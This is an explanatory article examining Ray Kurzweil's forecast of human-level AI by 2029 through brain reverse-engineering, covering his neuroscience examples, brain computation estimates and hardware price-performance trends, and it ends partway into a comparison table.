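# Kurzweil's forecast that reverse-engineering the brain would produce human-level AI by 2029

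## What did Ray Kurzweil predict in 2005?

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and author, best known for forecasting that computers will reach human-level intelligence by 2029. In 1976 he introduced a machine that reads print aloud to blind people, and he later built speech-recognition software. He started charting technology trends to time his inventions well, because he thinks most inventions fail through bad timing. In the published version of a July 2006 lecture, Kurzweil (2007) guessed that 95 percent of the groups sending him business plans could build what they promised, but that 95 percent of those projects would still fail because other things they depended on would not be ready.

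In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that reverse-engineering the brain would produce human-level machine intelligence by 2029. He argued that scientists would scan the human brain in finer and finer detail, work out the methods its regions use, and write those methods into software for computers as powerful as a brain. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps the date, which has not yet arrived, but bases its case on neural networks and language models (programs that learn from large quantities of text), so the method and the date he predicted now need to be judged separately.

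### The wording of the forecast

Kurzweil worded the forecast differently in different chapters of *The Singularity Is Near*. In the opening chapter, he predicted that by the end of the 2020s computers would pass the Turing test, which he took as a sign of "intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans". In the chapter on the brain, he expected a "functional simulation of human intelligence that passes the Turing test" by 2029. In the next chapter, he put "strong AI", by which he meant AI that exceeds human intelligence, at "around 2029". The first wording sets a deadline of the end of December 2029, but "around 2029" leaves room for a miss of a year or so.

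Kurzweil had already given the 2029 date in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and the publisher's short biography of him credits the prediction to both that book and its 2005 successor. He kept to the date in a later interview with O'Keefe (2013), *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, where he answered a question about when people could build a functioning artificial brain with "I've consistently said 2029". The predicted year has changed less than the term for what is supposed to arrive then.

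The Turing test comes from a 1950 paper by the mathematician Alan Turing. A judge converses by text with a person and a machine, each trying to seem human, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. Turing left the procedure loose, and Kurzweil thought he had done so on purpose. Kurzweil needed months to agree on detailed rules with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, who bet against him in 2002. Because people would define the test differently, Kurzweil did not expect machines to pass it on a single day. He expected early claims that knowledgeable observers, "probably including myself", would debunk, followed by a broad consensus that would form only well after machines had actually passed. This makes the forecast harder to settle than a single year suggests, because a dispute in 2029 over whether a machine had passed would be consistent with either success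 or failure.

### What he meant by human level

Kurzweil said that hardware with as much processing power as a brain was necessary for human abilities but not sufficient. By "human levels" he meant "all the diverse and subtle ways humans are intelligent". His examples were talent for music and art, creative ability, moving the body around, and recognising what other people feel and reacting suitably. He counted physical skill as a fundamental part of intelligence, and noted that the cerebellum, which coordinates muscles and skills, holds more than half of the brain's neurons.

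This definition is broader than the test he attached to it. A judge exchanging text with a machine can find out whether it gets a joke or notices that someone is upset, but not whether it can carry a tray across a crowded room. Kurzweil saw no simple way to pass the test without convincingly emulating the flexibility and subtlety of human intelligence, so he took passing it as a sign of the full range of human intelligence. If that inference is wrong, a machine could pass the test by 2029 and still not meet the definition.

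In the book, Kurzweil set the bar for the machine at an average, educated person. In his 2006 lecture he called passing the test "a very fuzzy horizon" because human musical intelligence, for example, ranges from a man whistling to Mozart. He also discussed a harder version, proposed by the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, in which a machine poses as an elite scientist and a distinguished member of the same field judges it. Kurzweil expected machines to pass Feigenbaum's version in at least some disciplines at about the same time as the ordinary test, and in all disciplines later. So the 2029 forecast does not include a machine as good as the best person in every field, which he expected in the 2030s.

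### Neurons, synapses and neural networks

Kurzweil based his forecast on the view that the brain is a machine whose working principles can be discovered. Its basic part is the neuron, or nerve cell. Branches called dendrites collect signals from other neurons, and the cell body combines them. When the total crosses a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a pulse down its output fibre, the axon. A synapse is the junction where one neuron's axon meets another's dendrite. Chemicals called neurotransmitters carry the signal across it, and the stronger the synapse, the more the sending neuron influences the receiving one. Kurzweil used round figures of a hundred billion neurons and a hundred trillion connections, organised into several hundred regions with different functions. He held that a person's knowledge, such as French or the plot of *War and Peace*, is stored in the pattern of connections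 and chemical concentrations.

An artificial neural network is a program that uses a much simplified version of this design. The idea dates to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts reduced the neuron to a unit that multiplies each incoming signal by a number representing the strength of its connection, adds up the results, and fires if the total is high enough. A network consists of layers of these units, each feeding the next. In the basic version that Kurzweil described, the connection strengths start out random, so the first answers are random too. A teacher, who may be a person or another program, marks each answer right or wrong, and the network strengthens the connections that favoured right answers and weakens those that favoured wrong ones. After enough examples, it answers correctly without help. Kurzweil reported experiments in which networks learned even though the teacher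 was right only 60 percent of the time.

In 2005, Kurzweil described neural networks as loosely modelled on mammalian brains, but he listed them among the techniques that AI researchers had developed on their own, before anyone could observe the brain in enough detail to help. He expected detailed studies of real neurons to contribute to more realistic and more complex networks, and he called this the current trend in the field. A network that takes nothing from the brain beyond the 1943 idea of an artificial neuron is therefore weak evidence that reverse-engineering worked.

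### Extracting methods and copying a brain

Suppose that a scanner could record a working brain in great detail. An engineer could use the record in two quite different ways.

One way to simulate the brain is to study what each region does and write software that does the same job by whatever means is convenient. Kurzweil called the result a functional simulation and compared it to artificial pancreases then in testing, which measured a patient's blood glucose and released insulin to keep it within range, much as the organ does. They did not simulate individual islet cells, and he saw no reason why they should. A functional simulation of the brain would likewise have human powers of recognition, reasoning and emotional understanding without being a copy of any particular person.

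The other approach is to copy a particular person's brain closely enough that the copy has the same memories, skills and personality and behaves as that person would. Kurzweil called this uploading, though the usual technical name is whole brain emulation. It requires far more detail, down to individual neurons and parts of neurons, and Kurzweil estimated that it would take a thousand times as much computing power. It also requires a different test, in which a judge who knows the person can't tell the upload from the original.

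Kurzweil granted that a perfect copy of a brain could in theory produce human-level AI without anyone understanding how it worked, but he thought this was "unlikely to work" in practice. Nobody can copy everything in a brain, so the copyist has to know what to keep. This includes knowing which molecules in the neurotransmitters matter, and whether to record their position and shape as well as their overall level. Kurzweil thought that much of the detail in a brain is random, and that separating it from the detail that carries memory and skill would require a sound theory of how the brain operates. The proof that such a theory was sound would be a functional simulation that passed the Turing test.

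Kurzweil expected human-level AI to come first and uploading to depend on it. He expected the computing and scanning needed for uploading to be available in the early 2030s, and he called the end of that decade a conservative projection for successful uploading. The absence of any uploaded human today is therefore not evidence against the 2029 forecast, although the two predictions are easy to confuse because both involve scanning the brain as a first step.

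Kurzweil had been less strict about this order a few years earlier. In a contribution to *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he sketched a scenario in which engineers copy the contents of a brain scan into a "neural computer" while understanding only the local processes, and he gave 2035 as the year this might produce a copy of himself. By 2006 he was calling copying without understanding "very unrealistic" and did not expect uploading until the 2040s. These dates are weak evidence, because 2035 was an illustration and the later remark came in a talk. Still, his expected date for uploading changed while his 2029 date for human-level AI stayed the same.

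### The Singularity, sixteen years later

Kurzweil set a later date, 2045, for the Singularity in the book's title. He defined it as a period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". He calculated that by then the machine intelligence people create in one year would be about a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

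Kurzweil expected human-level machines to improve themselves and eventually bring on the Singularity, but not within months. He compared a machine that had just passed the Turing test to a hundred people taken from a shopping mall and asked to improve human intelligence, who would not get far even with the design in front of them. The machine would first have to acquire the skills of trained scientists and engineers, so he described the 2030s as a period of consolidation.

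His choice of 2045 looks less well founded than this argument for a delay. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs his reasoning and objects that there is no obvious reason a billionfold margin should mark the point of rupture, when he already expected machines to match the computing capacity of all living people in the early 2030s. This objection applies only to the 2045 date, and his Turing-test forecast for 2029 has to be judged separately.

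### The parts of the forecast

Kurzweil's 2029 forecast follows from a chain of more specific claims, and the dates for most of them have already passed or are passing now. Each claim can be compared separately with what has happened so far.

| Part | What Kurzweil expected in 2005 | When |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Supercomputers, and later machines the size of a personal computer, have the capacity to emulate human intelligence | About 2010 and about 2020 |
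| Scanning | The resolution of brain scanning doubles every year; nanobots, robots small enough to travel through the brain's capillaries, then scan it from inside | From 2005 onwards; the 2020s |
| Modelling | Researchers have effective software models of human intelligence, and detailed models of every brain region | Mid-2020s; late 2020s |
| Route | Engineers build human-level AI by applying the principles that those models reveal | The 2020s |
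| Date | A computer passes the Turing test | By the end of 2029 |

The route to human-level AI is the hardest part of the forecast to pin down, because Kurzweil never said that the brain would supply everything. He wrote that by the later 2020s, AI builders would draw on tools taken directly from brain reverse-engineering, tools merely inspired by the brain, and tools with no basis in it. Read generously, that list could cover almost any successful AI system. Existing methods were good enough for narrow tasks, and he expected them to broaden, but he called the new insights that brain research would add "most important". He also wrote that a machine would command language and shared human knowledge well enough to pass the Turing test "with the completion of the human brain reverse-engineering project".

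## How was scanning the brain supposed to produce intelligent software?

In chapter 4 of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil called tapping into the brain's blueprint "the most compelling scenario for mastering the software of intelligence". The brain is a working example of what AI researchers want to build, and anyone with good enough instruments can look inside it.

Kurzweil knew that engineers can succeed without copying nature. Aircraft do not copy the physiology of birds, and chess programs search enormous trees of possible moves, whereas people recognise patterns. He granted that most technology had come from top-down engineering of this kind. He expected engineers to imitate nature more as their tools for studying it improved, but this was a guess about what they would find useful.

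### From scan to software

The first step was to scan the brain in more detail. Kurzweil compared the neuroscience of 2005 to studying an unfamiliar computer by placing magnetic sensors around it. An investigator might notice that one circuit board and the hard disk are both active whenever the computer updates a database, and guess that the disk stores the data. This shows roughly where and when activity occurs, but very little about how the computer works. Engineers copying a competitor's circuit board instead put probes at specific points and follow the signals as they change. Kurzweil expected brain scanning to allow similarly direct measurement in the 2020s, as resolution doubled every year and nanobots began recording from inside the capillaries.

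To reverse-engineer a brain region, researchers would need to scan only enough of its connections to work out the basic pattern. A region may have billions of neurons but only a limited number of types, and researchers can study each type separately, in a dish or in a living animal. They would combine the wiring pattern with the behaviour of each type to build a model of the region. They would then run the model through experiments that psychologists have already done on people or animals, compare the results, and move on to the next of the brain's several hundred regions.

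The next step, meant to turn neuroscience into AI, is to extract the region's algorithm, the procedure by which it transforms its input. Kurzweil argued that this procedure is usually simpler than the parts that carry it out. The equations for a single transistor are complicated, but a few formulas describe a circuit of several hundred transistors that multiplies two numbers. Similarly, the function of a group of neurons that compares when two events happened is easy to describe, even if the neurons' chemistry is complicated. Once researchers can describe that function, engineers can write software that performs it without simulating the chemistry.

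The transistor analogy assumes that brain regions, like a multiplying circuit, have short descriptions. The circuit has one because somebody designed it to multiply. Brain regions evolved without such a design, so whether every region has a comparably short description is an empirical question. Kurzweil's evidence was that the regions researchers had already modelled turned out to be simpler than their neurons.

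Engineers would then refine the extracted algorithms and combine them with existing AI methods. Kurzweil expected brain data to be most useful for "self-organizing" methods, such as neural networks, in which a program adjusts its own rules as it works through examples. In *How Neuronanotechnology Will Lead to Melding of Mind and Machine* (2007), the published text of his 2006 lecture, he expected general AI research and brain reverse-engineering, "working together", to produce a machine that could pass the Turing test.

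Kurzweil gave two small examples of brain research improving software. Kurzweil (2007) reported that Tomaso Poggio, an MIT vision researcher who had doubted that AI could learn anything from the brain, told him that findings about the early visual cortex had greatly improved the computer simulations of Poggio's group. Kurzweil said that his own speech-recognition software had also improved greatly after his team added transformations copied from the early stages of hearing. He gave no figures for either improvement, and both involve the first processing of sights and sounds, which is far from reasoning or conversation.

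The last step is to run the software on faster hardware. Signals between neurons take thousandths of a second, while computers in 2005 performed operations in billionths of a second. Kurzweil estimated that electronics were at least a million times faster. Machines can also copy what they learn to other machines. One of his companies spent years training a single research computer on thousands of hours of recorded speech, and any other computer could then load the result in seconds.

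In an August 2010 talk, Kurzweil said that even a perfect simulation of the brain would do nothing until someone trained it and filled it with knowledge, according to Wired's *Reverse engineering of human brain* (2010). Scanning was therefore meant to provide a design that could learn, rather than a finished mind.

The schedule depends on how quickly researchers can turn scan data into models. Kurzweil claimed that model-building was "only slightly behind" the supply of data, and in a Computerworld interview soon after the book came out he called it "a conservative expectation" that researchers would have accurate simulations of every brain region by the late 2020s. If understanding lags much further behind the data than he claimed, better scanners will produce larger databases but no new software. Much of his argument therefore depends on the models that already existed in 2005, two of which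 he described at length.

### A simulated cerebellum

Kurzweil used the example of a ten-year-old catching a fly ball to explain the cerebellum, which coordinates movement. In his account, the brain translates the ball's apparent movement directly into movements of the arms and legs, and practice adjusts the synapses of the cerebellum until the translation works. The brain never calculates the ball's path, which would require solving several differential equations at once, and then more equations to decide how to move.

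The cerebellum suits reverse-engineering because it has only a few types of neuron and repeats one wiring pattern billions of times. Mossy fibres carry signals from the rest of the brain to granule cells, which are tiny and extremely numerous. The granule cells feed the large Purkinje cells, which produce most of the output. Each Purkinje cell receives about 200,000 inputs, compared with about a thousand for a typical neuron. Climbing fibres, which come from a part of the brain stem called the inferior olive, appear to carry the signals that train the circuit.

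Javier Medina, Michael Mauk and their colleagues at the University of Texas Medical School built a simulation of this circuit up from individual cells. By Kurzweil's account, it had more than 10,000 neurons and 300,000 synapses, and included all the main cell types. A computer wired the cells at random within set rules, much as genes set general constraints on the wiring of a growing brain.

They then gave the simulation a classic learning experiment. In the version with human subjects, a tone sounds and a puff of air to the eyelid makes it close. After 100 to 200 trials of this, the subject closes the eye when the tone sounds alone. If the tone then sounds many times without the puff, the subject gradually stops responding. The tone acts as an ordinary input, and the puff supplies the training signal.

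After the researchers tuned several of its parameters, the simulation matched results from people and animals reasonably well, both in learning the response and in losing it. When they removed parts of the simulated network, the effects resembled those of damage to the cerebellum in rabbits.

The rabbit comparison is probably the better evidence. A model with many adjustable parameters can often be made to fit the experiment its builders have in mind. It is harder to explain away a model that, when damaged, also fails in the same way as rabbits with lesions, assuming nobody tuned it to the lesion results too, which is unclear from Kurzweil's account. The match suggests that the simulation captured something about how functions are divided among the parts of the real circuit.

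The simulation was still very small, with about 10,000 neurons and 300,000 synapses. Kurzweil put the number of neurons in the human cerebellum at fifty billion, and a single real Purkinje cell has about 200,000 inputs. He thought that enlarging the simulation would not be difficult. He may have been right, but a conditioned blink is among the simplest things an animal can learn, and a larger network that did the same thing would not show how a child learns to catch a ball.

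Kurzweil was more careful about this in the book than in his 2006 lecture. He wrote that the equations still needed refinement and that researchers understood the cerebellum relatively well because it is so uniform. He told the lecture audience that "it has been reverse engineered".

### Watts's model of hearing

Lloyd Watts, an engineer who studied the auditory system, developed software that reproduced what each region along the path from the ear does to the signal, without simulating individual neurons. That makes it a functional simulation in the sense that matters for Kurzweil's forecast.

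The model starts with the cochlea, the part of the inner ear that turns sound into nerve signals. Like the real one, the simulated cochlea is more sensitive to some frequencies than others and compresses loudness to handle both quiet and loud sounds. The next stage, the cochlear nucleus, picks out features such as sudden onsets and sharp edges in the spectrum. Further stages help locate the source of a sound. One computes the difference in its arrival time between the two ears, and another computes the difference in its loudness. The model has five parallel paths in all and shows what form the information takes at every stage.

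Watts insisted that his model of hearing run in real time, because live sound would expose it to difficult inputs that a modeller might not think to try. Kurzweil reported that the model matched the results of subtle experiments on human hearing. Watts also used it as the first stage of speech-recognition systems, where it could pick out one speaker from background noise, which Kurzweil said automated systems had not done before.

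Watts's auditory simulation is better evidence that brain research leads to AI than the cerebellum simulation, because Watts started from anatomy and produced useful software. Medina and Mauk's work showed that a detailed model of a circuit could learn as the circuit does, but nobody in Kurzweil's account applied an algorithm from it elsewhere. Kurzweil did not overstate the tests of the auditory simulation, saying in the lecture that matching human results did not prove it perfect, only that it was "pretty good".

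Watts also explained that he began at the sensors because scientists understand the real system well there. The modeller then works inward, using each stage to make sense of the next. He warned against copying structures whose purpose nobody knows. This is sensible advice, but it means that he succeeded on the easiest part of the problem. A researcher modelling the ear knows that the input is sound and has a fair idea of what the system must do with it, whereas deep in the cortex both the input and the task are unclear.

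The book includes a third approach, which does not require understanding how the brain works. Ted Berger and his colleagues at the University of Southern California stimulated slices of rat hippocampus, a region needed for forming long-term memories, millions of times and recorded the output that followed each input. They fitted a mathematical model to the results and put it on a chip, which they planned to test in animals as a replacement for the disabled region. Such a chip could be valuable for treating brain damage, but even an accurate table of inputs and outputs does not give AI engineers a principle to borrow.

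### The missing cortex

Kurzweil conceded that scientists understood the cerebral cortex less than any other part of the brain. This was a large concession, because he also credited the cortex with perception, planning, decision-making, most conscious thought and, apparently, language. A machine needs nearly all of these to pass the Turing test.

Researchers had only preliminary models of two visual areas, V1 and MT, and these did not go down to individual neurons. Kurzweil counted thirty-six other visual areas and said that scientists would need very high-resolution scans or precisely placed sensors to find out what they do. Vision was well studied, so the rest of the cortex was unlikely to be better understood.

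Emotion came even later in the order of work. Kurzweil regarded emotional intelligence, which for him included getting a joke and responding to music, as the most complex thing the brain does. He linked it to spindle cells, large neurons with long branches that reach many other regions. He estimated that a human brain has only about 80,000 of them, which he found remarkable. But the small number does little to simplify the task, because, as he accepted, researchers could not work out exactly what these cells do until they had better models of the regions they connect to.

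Colleagues often told Kurzweil that understanding the brain in detail would take a century or longer. He replied that they were assuming a constant rate of progress, while he expected exponential growth. He expected computing power to grow at least a millionfold within twenty years and brain scans to become far better, and concluded that researchers would have the tools to model the entire brain by the 2020s.

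The weak point in the argument is the assumption that better tools will lead to better models. More computing power lets researchers run a larger model of the cortex, but they still have to work out what it should contain. The evidence that modelling keeps pace with data came mostly from the cerebellum and the early stages of hearing, which Kurzweil singled out as unusually well understood.

### How much information is in the design?

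Kurzweil also argued, without relying on any particular model, that reverse-engineering the brain was manageable. The brain's initial design has to fit inside the human genome, which is fairly small, even though the adult brain looks hopelessly complicated.

The genome has about three billion base pairs at two bits each, which makes six billion bits, or roughly 800 million bytes. Much of that is repetition, such as a short sequence called Alu that recurs throughout the genome. Kurzweil calculated that compression would leave only 30 to 100 million bytes, less than the program file for Microsoft Word. He put the information in a mature brain at about a billion billion bits, roughly a billion times as much as in the compressed genome. The difference comes from randomness in the wiring and from what a person learns.

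Kurzweil used the Mandelbrot set to show how a small design can produce a complicated object. The set is an image that reveals new detail however far one zooms in, yet a computer draws it by repeating a formula only a few characters long. He thought the genome specified the cerebellum in a similar way, by describing a handful of neuron types and one module, which the growing brain repeats billions of times with some random variation. He estimated that this description takes up tens of thousands of bytes.

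In his August 2010 talk, Kurzweil estimated how much code it would take to simulate a brain. According to Wired, he reasoned that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, that about half of that concerns the brain, and that 25 million bytes comes to a million lines of code. Terry Sejnowski, who led a computational neuroscience laboratory at the Salk Institute, agreed that a million lines might be enough.

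The biologist P. Z. Myers attacked this reasoning on his blog the same month, arguing that the genome contains no description of a brain separate from the process of development. Genes carry instructions for making proteins and help control when each cell makes them. A brain forms only as cells divide, move, signal to their neighbours and respond to their surroundings. Getting from the DNA sequence to a brain would require reproducing all that activity, including how proteins fold and interact.

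Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to work from the genome. Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Responds To PZ Myers* quotes him as saying that Myers had not attended the talk and had apparently relied on inaccurate press reports. He said his plan drew on many kinds of study, including research on the molecules of single neurons, scans of connection patterns, and the behaviour of groups of neurons.

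Some of the coverage was careless. Gizmodo's headline, *Reverse engineering of human brain likely by 2020*, gave a date ten years too early. The book also supports Kurzweil on the main point. In chapter 4, he uses the genome to estimate how complicated the brain's design is, and relies on scans and experiments to find the design itself. Myers's criticism therefore does not apply to his method.

You can infer little from the length of a program unless you know what machine will run it, and the machine that runs the genome is a living embryo. This weakens the reassurance Kurzweil drew from the figures. He had partly anticipated the problem. He allowed for the information in the proteins that control genes and in the cell's machinery for making proteins, and judged that it would not change the total much. He may well be right, since the laws of chemistry also take few bytes to describe. A short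 description of the brain could exist in this sense.

But a short description can be extremely hard to find. Someone who had seen only the Mandelbrot image, perhaps blurred, would struggle to work back to the formula. Neuroscientists have a similar problem, because they have the finished brain and want the rule that produced it. The size of the genome gives them some reason to think a compact rule exists, but almost no information about how long it will take to find, which a forecast with a date also has to estimate.

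### "No simple tricks"

In chapter 5, Kurzweil came close to saying that reverse-engineering the brain was the only way to build human-level AI, rather than just a promising one. He wrote that no "simple tricks, short of fully mastering the principles of human intelligence" would let a computer convincingly imitate human conversation, even by text alone. He credited Turing with this insight.

The premise can be read strictly or loosely. On the strict reading, people have to understand the principles of human intelligence before they can build a machine that converses like a person. This fits chapter 4, where Kurzweil described understanding the "software of intelligence" as the purpose of brain reverse-engineering. On the looser reading, only the machine has to master the principles, and its builders might never learn them. The strict reading supports reverse-engineering the brain much better,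 because on the looser one engineers could succeed by some other method and learn why it worked only later, if at all.

Kurzweil applied the same reasoning to translation. He called it a "Turing-level task", meaning that a machine would need a full human understanding of language to translate as well as a person, and he expected it to be among the last skills at which machines would match people. Yet a few lines later he described a system by Franz Josef Och, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, that had recently won a competition run by a US government agency. The system derived its own statistical rules from millions of words of existing translations.

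In the 2006 lecture, Kurzweil described a system he had seen at Google that translated between English and Arabic, though nobody on the team spoke Arabic, and said that it "compared equally to human professional translators". Taken at face value, this means that software had reached human level at a task he had said a year earlier required full human understanding, by learning from text with no contribution from brain research. It was a passing remark, and he may have been too generous to the system. Still, it is hard to hold both views without giving up the strict reading of the premise.

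Kurzweil also discussed backpropagation, a way of training neural networks that works out how much each connection contributed to the network's error and adjusts its strength to reduce that error. Research on neural networks recovered with this method in the 1980s, after a setback in 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest kind of network could not tell whether a line drawing was fully connected. Kurzweil wrote that backpropagation was "not a feasible model" of learning in a real brain, because mammals do not appear to have the backward connections it would need, but that in computers it could solve a wide range of pattern-recognition problems. Elsewhere in the book he described pattern recognition as the bulk of what the human brain does, though he called dealing naturally with language the most challenging task of all for AI.

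## Where did the year 2029 come from?

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy hardware with the computing capacity of a brain by around 2020 and that the software would take "about a decade longer", which put human-level AI at the end of the 2020s. He based the hardware date on an estimate of how much computing a brain does and a curve fitted to a century of computer prices. He made no such calculation for the extra decade of software. He had already published the 2029 date in 1999, so the arithmetic in the book supports a forecast he had made earlier.

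### How much computing does a brain do?

Kurzweil compared brains and computers by calculations per second (cps). Because nobody can measure this directly in a brain, he took regions that researchers had already modelled, estimated how many cps a computer would need to do the same job, and scaled the results up to the whole brain.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had done this for the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that begins processing an image before sending it to the brain. The retina detects edges and motion in about a million small regions of the image, some ten million times a second in total. From his decades of work on robot vision, Moravec estimated that a computer needs about 100 instructions to match each detection, or a billion instructions per second to match the retina's 0.02 grams of neurons. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much,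 so the same ratio gives 75 trillion instructions per second, or roughly 100 trillion (10¹⁴).

Kurzweil got similar answers from the two models he described at length in chapter 4. Watts estimated that locating sounds as well as a person does takes 10¹¹ cps. The regions responsible hold at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons, so multiplying by a thousand gives 10¹⁴ cps again for the whole brain. The Texas simulation of the cerebellum used about 10⁸ cps for 10⁴ neurons, or 10,000 cps per neuron, which comes to 10¹⁵ cps for a brain of 10¹¹ neurons. Kurzweil adopted a more conservative figure of 10¹⁶ cps because reverse-engineering was at an early stage.

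He thought the agreement between these estimates supported the method. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three assume that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per gram or per neuron as the parts researchers had modelled, which handle sight, sound and movement. If the tissue that handles language and planning does much more computing, all three estimates are too low.

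Kurzweil estimated the computing power needed to upload a particular person by counting signals between neurons. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by a thousand connections each and assumed that each connection resets in five milliseconds, which gives about 10¹⁶ signals per second. He then allowed a thousand calculations per signal to capture the complex behaviour of the dendrites and other parts of the neuron. The total is 10¹⁹ calculations per second, a thousand times his estimate for reproducing the brain's functions.

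His memory estimates are rougher. An expert knows about 100,000 "chunks" of a subject, such as positions in chess. Kurzweil assumed that this professional knowledge might be as little as 1 percent of what a person knows, which would make 10 million chunks in total. Based on his experience designing software, he allowed a million bits per chunk, so functional simulation would need 10¹³ bits, a little over a terabyte. For uploading, he allowed 10,000 bits for each of 10¹⁴ connections, or 10¹⁸ bits.

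In a blog post, the machine-learning researcher Dettmers (2015) objected that Kurzweil had based his estimate on the neuroscience of 2005 and never updated it. Dettmers pointed to newer evidence that the brain's connections process information as well as carry it, and argued that such discoveries raise estimates of the brain's computing power by many orders of magnitude. This objection applies most directly to the uploading figure, which depends on what happens inside each neuron. The 10¹⁶ figure for functional simulation would be too low only if unmodelled regions use these mechanisms to compute far more than the retina does.

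A later and much more thorough estimate was close to Kurzweil's. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, studied the question for Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to know when AI might do the work people do. He consulted more than 30 experts, considered four estimation methods, and thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) is enough to match the brain at its tasks. That is a tenth of Kurzweil's working figure and equals the top of his range before he added a margin. The true requirement could well be higher, but the brain estimate doesn't look like the weak part of Kurzweil's derivation.

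### When would $1,000 buy that much?

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is his claim that information technologies improve exponentially, even as one technical method replaces another. He put it into equations in the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*. In these equations, V is the computing power that a given sum of money buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Better knowledge produces better computers, so V = c₁W. Better computers also help people gain knowledge faster, so dW/dt = c₂V. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge therefore grows in proportion to how much already exists, which is exponential growth.

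He then added that the money people spend on computing also grows exponentially. This makes the growth rate itself rise, so that doublings come closer together. In Kurzweil's data, computing power took three years to double at the start of the twentieth century, two years by its middle and only one by 2005. With S as the cps that $1,000 buys, the formula he fitted to the data amounts to:

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

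The formula gives 10¹⁶ cps for $1,000 around 2023. In chapter 3, Kurzweil read 2025 off his chart, then argued for about 2020 because he saw two ways to beat the trend. Chips built for one kind of calculation could provide a thousand times more computation per dollar, which he thought would save about eight years. People could also use the capacity of computers on the internet, at least 99 percent of which was idle. The book therefore gives three dates for the same threshold, and Kurzweil used the earliest to reach the end of the 2020s.

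Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy enough computing power to upload a human brain in the early 2030s, about a decade after it could buy enough to simulate the brain's functions. Uploading needs a thousand times more computing power, which takes ten doublings to reach. For the same reason, he wasn't worried about errors in the brain estimate. He calculated that if it were a thousand times too low, the Singularity would come only about eight years later. That calculation depends on fast doubling, and if computing power doubles every eighteen months, the delay would be fifteen years.

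### The decade for software

In a lecture published in 2007, Kurzweil predicted that by 2029, $1,000 would buy a thousand times the 10¹⁶ calculations per second he thought sufficient. On that schedule, the date of human-level AI depends on how long the software takes. A timeline in Computerwoche, a German computing magazine, has computers able to simulate the entire brain in 2025 and machines matching human intelligence in 2030.

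AI Impacts tried to reconstruct why Kurzweil thought the software would be ready. He reasoned that brain data were doubling about once a year and that models kept pace with the data, so understanding of the brain was also growing exponentially. AI Impacts objected that he never compared this growth with hardware progress or measured it in years, so it is unclear whether the software would arrive in time.

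A growth rate alone does not determine a finishing date. Suppose, for illustration, that understanding of the brain doubled every year from 2005. If researchers started with a thousandth of what they needed, they would finish in 2015. If they started with a millionth, they would finish in 2025, and with a billionth, in 2035. To choose among these dates, Kurzweil needed a unit of understanding, a starting value and a finishing value, and he had none of these.

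For hardware, Kurzweil had a unit (calculations per second, or cps, per $1,000), a century of prices and a target of 10¹⁶ cps. In the appendix he wrote that similar formulas apply to "our knowledge of human intelligence", but the data he fitted there were for computers. A reader could easily think the whole forecast is as precise as the hardware curve.

Cheaper computing could deliver part of the forecast without any progress in neuroscience. Supercomputers would reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and later a $1,000 machine would too, with enough memory. Even setting that target took only a few small brain models that existed by 2005. But the further decade to 2029 depends on reverse-engineering the brain, which was supposed to supply the software. If engineers found another way to write the software, they could use the same cheap hardware, but Kurzweil's argument would give no reason to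 expect success in 2029 rather than 2019 or 2049.

### Checking the hardware forecast

*An AI visionary looks forward to the best of all possible worlds* (Honigmann, 2024), a Spectator review of Kurzweil's 2024 book, reports that a dollar bought about 12 million computations per second (cps) in 2005 and about 48 billion "today". That is a 4,000-fold gain, or about twelve doublings. The book's price data end in 2023, so the doubling time was about eighteen months. Doubling every year for those eighteen years would have given a gain of about 260,000-fold. At 48 billion cps per dollar, $1,000 buys 4.8 × 10¹³ cps, about 1/200 of 10¹⁶ cps.

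The figures in *The Singularity is Nearer* are somewhat better for Kurzweil. He wrote that a dollar, after inflation, bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, and that the amount was doubling about every sixteen months. If the 2005 figure was 12 million computations per second (cps), a dollar now bought about 134 billion, so Honigmann's 48 billion probably comes from an earlier point in the data. On the higher figure, $1,000 bought 1.3 × 10¹⁴ cps, still about 75 times short.

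*Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay for the twentieth anniversary of the 2005 book, also puts the shortfall at two orders of magnitude, using Kurzweil's own data. The last machine in those data is Google's TPU v5e, a 2023 chip for running neural networks. Kurzweil's fitted formula reaches 10¹⁶ in 2023, so hardware was about six doublings behind it. Kurzweil nevertheless wrote in the 2024 book that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity".

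His data show fast, fairly steady growth, but doublings have not sped up as the 2005 appendix predicted. *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a reader's review of the new book, calculates from the book's main chart that computing per dollar doubled every 18.4 months over eighty years. Kurzweil's figure for 1969 to 2016, a 2.8-billion-fold gain, also implies a doubling about every eighteen months. Since 2005 the doubling time has been sixteen months, which is slightly shorter but still far from one year.

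Any test with newer chips has to state their numerical precision, which is the number of bits used for each number. Kurzweil's measure, calculations per second (cps), does not specify the precision, which can change the result by a factor of two. The online post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* lists $1,000 worth of Nvidia's H100 chip as performing 6.5 × 10¹³ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1.3 × 10¹⁴ on 8-bit numbers.

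The research group Epoch AI avoids the problem by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits. It calculated that the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10¹² of these "bit-operations" per second. The best value it found was Google's TPU v6e, at 3.6 × 10¹² per dollar. Dividing by eight gives a rough figure for 8-bit work.

| What $1,000 buys | Precision | cps | Times short of 10¹⁶ |
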